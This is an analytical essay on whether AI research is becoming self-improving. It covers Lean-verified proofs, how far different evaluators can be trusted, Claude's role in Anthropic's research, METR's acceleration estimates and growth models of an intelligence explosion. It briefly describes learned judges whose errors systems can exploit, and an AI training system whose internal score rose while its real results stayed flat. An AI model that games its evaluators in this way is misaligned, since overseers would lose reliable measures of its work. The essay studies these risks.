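
The programs could do this because checking a proof requires no insight, although finding one may take genius. Similarly, it is easier to multiply 89 by 97 than to find the factors of 8,633. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, which has to approve every proof. The kernel applies fixed rules to decide whether each step is valid.

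A proof checker also remains useful as problems get harder, whereas a benchmark can become too easy, because mathematicians can always state a harder theorem and the same rules will apply to its proof. So a fixed evaluator can check work far beyond anything it could produce itself.

The checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people care about. Here the statement was short: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is a negative even integer or 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, more than a year before the proof. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

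Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's usual symbol for whole numbers includes zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because a proof of the faulty statement would pass Lean's check.

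Long statements are also hard to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

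A valid Lean proof does not show that the written argument beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow did not follow the written proof. An AI that translates a faulty argument into Lean can fix its errors in the process. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem proved in Lean, but people can't use the Lean version to check the explanation they read.

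The checkers also changed during 2026. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July a false proof passed both the official kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker, and that developers proposed a fix within an hour of the bug report. Joachim Breitner then closely supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker's logic is consistent if standard set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The check that took 3 minutes 15 seconds used a newer version of con-leche than the one supplied with Lean, because the supplied version did not support one type of definition in the Riemann proof.

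Claude therefore helped write con-leche, one of the programs that checked Claude's proof. That would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker, but checkers that Claude had not written also accepted the proof. The software improved, but it still requires every step to follow from accepted axioms.

The Riemann proof did not improve Claude. To turn such results into a self-improvement loop, a company would have to train a model on them, and the model's gains in mathematics would have to carry over to AI research, where most questions have no formal statement.

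### Whether self-improvement is only as real as its verification

Chen and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification". They rank the ways of judging an improvement by how far each can be trusted.

| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Need an exact statement |
| Results of running a program | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Cover only some cases |
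| Learned judges | Reward models, language models as graders | Make mistakes that a system can exploit |
| A model's own signals | Confidence, agreement between its answers | Can reinforce its errors |

The lower levels apply to more tasks, but Chen and colleagues observe that systems have improved themselves most where the upper levels were available. They call this a qualitative pattern and have not measured it. In one experiment they cite on the bottom level, models criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount that changed fell by 55%. When the models received a single outside check in the third round, they began making larger changes again.

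A simple calculation shows why verification matters so much. Let q be the share of proposed changes that really help, a the chance that the evaluator accepts a helpful change, and b the chance that it accepts an unhelpful one. The share of accepted changes that help is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose 1% of proposals help, and the evaluator accepts 90% of those and 5% of the rest (b = 5%). Then only 15% of the accepted changes are real improvements. Cutting b to 0.1% raises that share to 90%, and a proof checker with b = 0 raises it to 100%, however poor the other proposals are.

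The formula also counts against the slogan, because the result depends on q, the share of proposals that are helpful. With the original evaluator, raising q from 1% to 20% would raise the share of real improvements among accepted changes from 15% to 82%, so a more capable system can partly make up for a weak evaluator.

Carlini's compiler supports the view that an improvement loop needs both good verification, to keep real improvements, and a system that can come up with them. The agents got stuck on Linux until they had a better way to find their errors, as Chen and colleagues would expect. But the 16-bit code had a clear limit that could be checked from the file size alone, and the agents still couldn't write code small enough to meet it. Likewise, the project got much further with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

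An AI system can also sometimes change how it uses the evaluator people gave it. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. It worked for several weeks without human help, choosing data, starting runs and deciding what to keep, and it came eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on the external target stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It could detect the fault only because it could compare the score with the external target, which people had chosen.

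## AI doing AI research at Anthropic

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Claude plays a much larger part in building its successors. It writes most of Anthropic's code, runs many of the company's experiments and has begun to propose some of its own. Each new version can take over more of the work on the next one, whereas engineers with faster processors still made the decisions themselves. How much this process differs from bootstrapping in compilers and chip design depends on which parts of the research Claude now does.

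### What Claude does and what people decide

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company's Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, describes the division of labour that spring.

| Stage | What Claude does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Writes most of it, often from a loosely stated problem | Supply the goal |
| Reviewing code | Checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws | Review it too, but can't keep up with the amount |
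| Running a specified experiment | Matches or beats skilled researchers | Choose the goal and the measure of success |
| Designing experiments | Designed every experiment in one safety project | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules |
| Setting direction | Lags well behind people | Decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach |

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been a few percent before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

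Some of the extra code is also for work that people would have left undone. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on them, so they did not save Anthropic four years of research.

A staff survey gives a lower figure. In March, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings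 and thinking. The evaluation group METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

A controlled experiment would be more reliable, but the spread of AI has made one difficult to run. When METR tried to compare developers' speed with and without AI, more and more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helps most, which would make the measured speedup too low. METR (2026) adds that it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

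### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

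The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating 52 as a speedup for real training. Comparing models is more informative, and shows a very large gain in under a year. But the gain is in the kind of work AlphaEvolve does, where people choose the goal and a program can calculate the score.

Another project left more of the choices to Claude. Anthropic asked a group of agents to investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and reached 97%. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

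The agents also had more time. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours. The agents may have had better ideas than the researchers, or they may have tried many more ordinary ones. We can't tell which from the two percentages, though either would be useful to a company that can afford the computing.

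### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately. From sessions in early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

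Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.51 × 0.49/129 + 0.64 × 0.36/129) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points, so the rise of 13 points is probably real but its size is uncertain.

A score of 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had done badly. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose both rates apply to Mythos Preview, and let f be the share of all decisions that resemble the first group. Claude would win half of all comparisons if

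0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) = 0.5,

which gives f ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to be going wrong about two-thirds of the time for Claude to match them overall, and Anthropic's researchers are presumably better than that.

These were also decisions within an investigation that someone had already chosen. Deciding what to check next when a run crashes takes judgement, but it is much easier to score than deciding what a team should study for the next year.

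### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If Claude is speeding up research on Claude, the models should be improving faster. METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to find out whether they were. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

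METR measured Anthropic's progress on AECI, the company's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

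The result depends considerably on the method. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

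A single large jump could also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models count against that reading, and including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The forum user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. If the jump came from moving to a larger family of models, it might not happen again, so 1.63 might be the better guide to the current pace. But dprkay chose which models to include in the fit, and the graph has few points.

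### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

That is 80% of the increase, not of all progress. Suppose the earlier rate was 1, the current rate is 1.9, and the contributions add up. AI then supplies 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the rate without it would be 1.18. Progress would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it (1.9/1.18). If the true acceleration is only 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3.

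Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could speed up other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR could not publish its reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

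There is some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway, since it disclosed the redactions and has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

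A faster rise in benchmark scores doesn't by itself show that AI did the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of training can therefore speed up progress whether people or AI invented it. Readers can't infer AI's role from METR's 1.9 without the interviews and internal measurements that Anthropic withheld.

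METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

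### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met that standard on any task.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These are faults in judging what is worth pursuing and what the results mean, so reading more papers or writing more code would not fix them.

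Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Claude was 17 points ahead on Epoch's real work. The index therefore understated Claude's ability relative to GPT-6.2 Astra, which gives some support to the idea that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Such an index can miss differences that matter a great deal in research, and METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the same index.

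People may also reject work that passes an automatic check. METR's *Notes* report a March finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still say the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

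Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Anthropic's test of next steps calls for caution because Claude was the judge. It favoured the researchers on the 127 moments when they had chosen well, so it didn't automatically prefer the choices of other copies of Claude, but a milder bias could still have raised the 64%.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Claude can fail to replace a researcher on every one of Epoch's tasks and still make a researcher at Anthropic much faster. Epoch, which studies trends in AI and does not train frontier models, asked for finished research that one of its employees could have handed in. METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people choose the projects, correct the agents and throw out bad results.

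In December 2025 OpenAI said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI's models helped with its Jalapeño chip, but we can't tell from that how much they speed up research on the next model.

### Faster experiments or better ideas

So far, AI at Anthropic has mainly made coding and testing faster. Its judgement about what to do next is improving within a given investigation, but there is little public evidence that it can choose research directions well. METR's 1.9 can't separate the two, because progress depends on their product. If a laboratory tests N ideas a year, a share h of them work, and each success brings an average gain of g, then

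progress per year = N × h × g.

If a team tests 100 ideas and 10% succeed, it has 10 successes. It can get 20 by testing 200 ideas at the same success rate, or by choosing better ideas so that 20% of 100 succeed. The benchmark scores would rise by the same amount either way.

A commenter on the forum version of a note by Kwa, a METR researcher, had experienced the first of these. The commenter's team could test product ideas much faster with AI but found good ones about as often as before. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* similarly says that people have the ideas and models carry them out about ten times as fast. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, and Cotra's article infers a total speedup of about tenfold, but neither figure measures whether the ideas have improved.

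The difference matters because the gains from faster execution are limited. Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and Claude did everything else instantly, each researcher could get at most 1/0.05 = 20 times as much done. Like the chip designers who no longer had to choose gates, the researchers would then spend all their time on the part that hadn't sped up. The company already has more ideas than it can pursue and more code than people can review.

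Anthropic answers that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. On this view, a laboratory could make a lot of progress with ordinary ideas and very fast testing. That is plausible for the next few models but less convincing for a loop that has to continue for many rounds, because the easiest ordinary ideas to find will run out first.

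Anthropic also thinks that research taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then learns. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, so a weakness in one model may not last long. However, Claude judged those sessions too, and fixing an obscure fault in a cluster of computers has a clear end, because the fault is either gone or still there.

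A laboratory could compare how well Claude and senior researchers choose experiments by separating that choice from the work of running them. The researchers would write one list of ideas for improving a model, and Claude would write another from the same information. The same agents would then test the ideas on both lists, with equal experiment compute for each idea and without knowing who proposed it. Because the execution is identical, any difference in the share of ideas that work would come from the choice of ideas.

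The test would need about 700 experiments if 10% of the researchers' ideas work and 15% of Claude's do. With 350 ideas from each, the difference would be about twice its standard error. If each experiment takes 1,000 hours on an H100 at $2 an hour, all 700 would cost about $1.4 million, a tiny part of Anthropic's computing budget. Anthropic would then have to try the successful ideas on larger models, because results from small tests may not hold there.

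Repeating the test with each new Claude would be more informative than running it once. As in the swap test for coding agents, Anthropic would change only the model that picks the ideas, not the agents that run them. If the newer model's list had a higher success rate, the loop would be improving research judgement. If newer models only got through their lists faster, with the same share of successes, Anthropic would have a better research assistant but would still need people to decide what it should work on.

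Records of past experiments would be easier to examine but harder to interpret. A falling success rate might mean that Claude was proposing worse ideas, or only that the easy improvements were gone. METR's staff have publicly tried something similar by sorting the contributions of people and agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Because the contest's goal never changes, the results can show whether agents have good ideas about a known problem, but not whether they would have chosen a better problem to work on.

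## Whether the AI research loop can sustain itself

If Claude learned to choose research directions as well as Anthropic's best people do, the designer would be inside the loop and would improve with every round, unlike chip engineers and compiler writers. If the designers' unchanging brains were all that limited the older loops, AI research should keep accelerating. But a better researcher also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cunningham and colleagues have modeled how strong the feedback must be to make up for that.

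### Discoveries that affect later discoveries

One analysis of the AI research loop starts from Jones's growth model. A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the amount researchers add to it each year. Past discoveries give researchers something to build on, but they also leave fewer easy improvements to find. The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, here called a, measures the net effect.

If a is 0.3, raising A by 1% raises Ȧ by 0.3% with the same number of researchers. The growth rate, Ȧ/A, therefore falls by about 0.7%. It rises as technology advances only if a is above 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

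The Moore's Law figures allow a rough estimate for chips. Density doubled about 25 times while the research needed for each doubling grew 18-fold, which is 4.17 doublings. If results are proportional to the number of researchers, then

a = 1 − 4.17/25 ≈ 0.83.

The engineers had better computers every year, so this value already includes whatever help the computers gave them.

### Adding an AI that does research

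AI research has another source of feedback, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make an AI more capable, and a more capable AI finds better algorithms. Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and h the percentage by which Ȧ rises when capability rises by 1%. The strength of the core loop is c × h, and acceleration sustains itself if

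a + c × h > 1.

The sum plays the same role as the exponent r in Ord's model of capability, so when the sum is below 1, efficiency keeps growing but its growth rate falls.

The values in this table are made up. Training compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed in both loops, which differ only in how much a more capable AI helps with the research.

| | Fading loop | Accelerating loop |
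|---|---|---|
| Effect of past discoveries, a | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Effect of efficiency on capability, c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of capability on research, h | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Sum, a + c × h | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Time for the 1st doubling of efficiency | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |

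In the fading loop, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Without the AI it would take 62% longer, so the AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows. In the accelerating loop, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Efficiency can't become infinite, so at least one of the elasticities would have to fall before then, making the acceleration temporary.

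Earlier technologies had little or nothing like the core loop. A better variety of wheat cannot do the research to find the next one. Faster chips did help engineers design chips, but Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implies an elasticity of only 0.012, which would hardly change the sum. The constant-brains explanation is right that AI research adds a kind of feedback that earlier industries lacked, but it is wrong to treat that feedback as decisive, because the fading loop has it too.

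### Why full automation is not enough

In this model, Good's intelligence explosion may not follow even when machines design better machines. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. If the next doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, that doubling takes 25% longer, even though no person is slowing the work down.

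AI research may be able to accelerate without full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate if capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research a given stock of chips can do on those tasks) both improve fast enough.

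Improvements in efficiency and capability can't substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves, the AI does its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to handle more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing time. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers.

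### 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to the threshold. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted for its own use, and reasoned roughly as follows.

Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so have the main inputs to research, people and experiment compute. Doubling research effort has therefore coincided with roughly doubling efficiency. Models have gained about 6.5 points on the index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, so one more point takes about 15% more efficiency (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15), and therefore about 15% more research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that is one point better has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

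Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have to become 15% more productive when its staff switched to Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI did not speed up research at all at the start of that period, and that by the end it had made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. Sixteen equal steps that multiply to 4 are about 9% each. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, the loop gain is

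6.5 × ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.56.

They consider fourfold very likely too high, so the true average was probably lower still. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, which an average would not show. If each of the first eight points had added 2% and each of the last eight 17%, the total would also be about fourfold, but the loop would already have passed the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates of algorithmic progress by close to a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates. If research inputs still tripled every year, these estimates would move the threshold as follows.

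| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% is enough. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Their comparison of 15% with 9% helps organize the question, but the data can't yet show whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

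The calculation also shows a weakness of AI research compared with chip design. For chips, doubling the research effort went with about six doublings of density (25/4.17), while in AI it has gone with about one doubling of efficiency. The comparison is loose, because the AI figure counts computing power as well as people, but it suggests that AI research has had less help from its own past discoveries, which leaves the core loop with more to make up for.

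### Whether METR's findings change the estimate

METR's July 2026 note about this model and the September version of the paper both came before METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's November finding that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is good evidence that the core loop has become stronger. But Anthropic was adding people and computers at the time, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without those additions.

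The same caution applies to Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But the threshold concerns the speed of progress, and a company could cross it and later slow down.

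The calibration can use Cotra's estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, instead of the fourfold figure. Staff have informally estimated about twelvefold. A tenfold speedup meets the 15% threshold if it took no more than 6.5 × ln(10) ≈ 15 points of progress to reach. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic has built stronger models since, so the average still falls slightly short of the threshold.

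The most recent points matter more than the average. Going from fourfold to tenfold would meet the threshold if it took no more than 6.5 × ln(2.5) ≈ 6 points. In Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's best unreleased model gained 10.5 points between August and November, but on Anthropic's version of the index, whose points may differ in size. The newer evidence therefore brings the loop closer to the threshold but doesn't clearly put it over. It also concerns only researchers' labour, which is not the only input research needs.

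### Experiment compute

An AI researcher with an idea for a better model still has to train something to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. AI researchers have to wait for a share of their company's chips, just as chip engineers in the older loops had to wait for a factory.

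Tadepalli uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to show how much this matters:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would take 66 times the labour. Kwa guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace, which is close to this estimate, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2.

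In this formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. That may be too generous. If the inputs are harder to substitute, the relationship might look more like the one for two necessary parts of training, with P for progress and each input starting at 1:

1/P = 0.55/labour + 0.45/compute.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Progress under Greenblatt's formula | Progress if inputs are harder to substitute |
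|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 times |

The two formulas give nearly the same results for today's small speedups but completely different results for very large ones. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test which is more accurate by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

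Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, as a good idea whose value was not clear from small experiments. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it looked unimpressive. It became important when models grew.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem, in which an algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. Capability would then stop rising once the algorithms needed more compute than the available chips could provide. They also suggest that researchers might find a way around this limit. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they expected such runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as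 university laboratories already do. No frontier company has had to try this for long, so past progress gives little indication of how well it would work.

A company can also use the money its models earn to buy more chips, then use those chips to build more capable models that earn more. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not, but its speed is limited by how quickly chips can be made and data centres built.

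### Cotra and Tadepalli on Anthropic's speedup

Cotra derives her tenfold estimate by working backwards from METR's finding that the rate of progress had doubled. She treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so software has to account for the whole increase. To double total growth, software has to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of that growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

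Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. A speedup of 2 to 3 times then needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research has also been using up the easy discoveries faster, and hiring has not sped up to compensate, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times.

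By tenfold she means that it is as if every researcher lived through ten days for each calendar day. Having ten times as many employees would help much less, because they would get in one another's way. She writes that if such speedups compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires the sum in Cunningham and colleagues' condition to stay above 1 throughout, and her estimate of the current speedup can't establish that it will.

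Cotra's number is also higher than Kwa's because it estimates what would double the growth of capability, while Kwa's estimates what would double research output. Part of capability growth comes from training compute that AI does not speed up. Cotra also allowed for the easy discoveries having already been made.

In Cotra's reasoning, experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, which Tadepalli (2026) considers unrealistic in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them K times the compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. To double software progress, AI then has to make researchers only twice as productive, rather than the 3.5 times needed if compute keeps growing at its old rate.

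Tadepalli also uses the formula's proportions to split the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, crediting 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is still attributed to other causes. This doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Some Anthropic staff told METR that they are now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code.

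Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is consistent with Tadepalli's argument, since Anthropic can keep moving compute into research. But his argument is a strong reason not to read METR's result as showing that software progress could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

The division of credit depends on how easily Anthropic could get the extra compute. Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, but acknowledges that this is probably false, because the company has to buy chips or take them from training and from paying customers. If the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, AI's share would rise from 55% to 80%. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for the compute, since Anthropic had a use for it only because AI had sped up its researchers. That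 would be reasonable in a history of 2026, but it wouldn't help predict what happens when the extra chips run out.

This dispute is therefore about how much faster Anthropic's research compute grew once AI began to help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and includes a first snapshot. A series of these snapshots going back to early 2025 would nearly settle the dispute.

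### The case for a software-driven explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought that software alone might produce an explosion. They assume that AI has already fully automated AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Their key quantity is the return to software research, usually written r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This r differs from Ord's exponent, though both have a threshold of 1. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the AI labour the chips can supply, which is more than enough for the next doubling.

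If AI researchers never duplicated one another's work, each doubling of efficiency would take 29% less time than the one before with an r of 2, and 15% more time with an r of 0.83.

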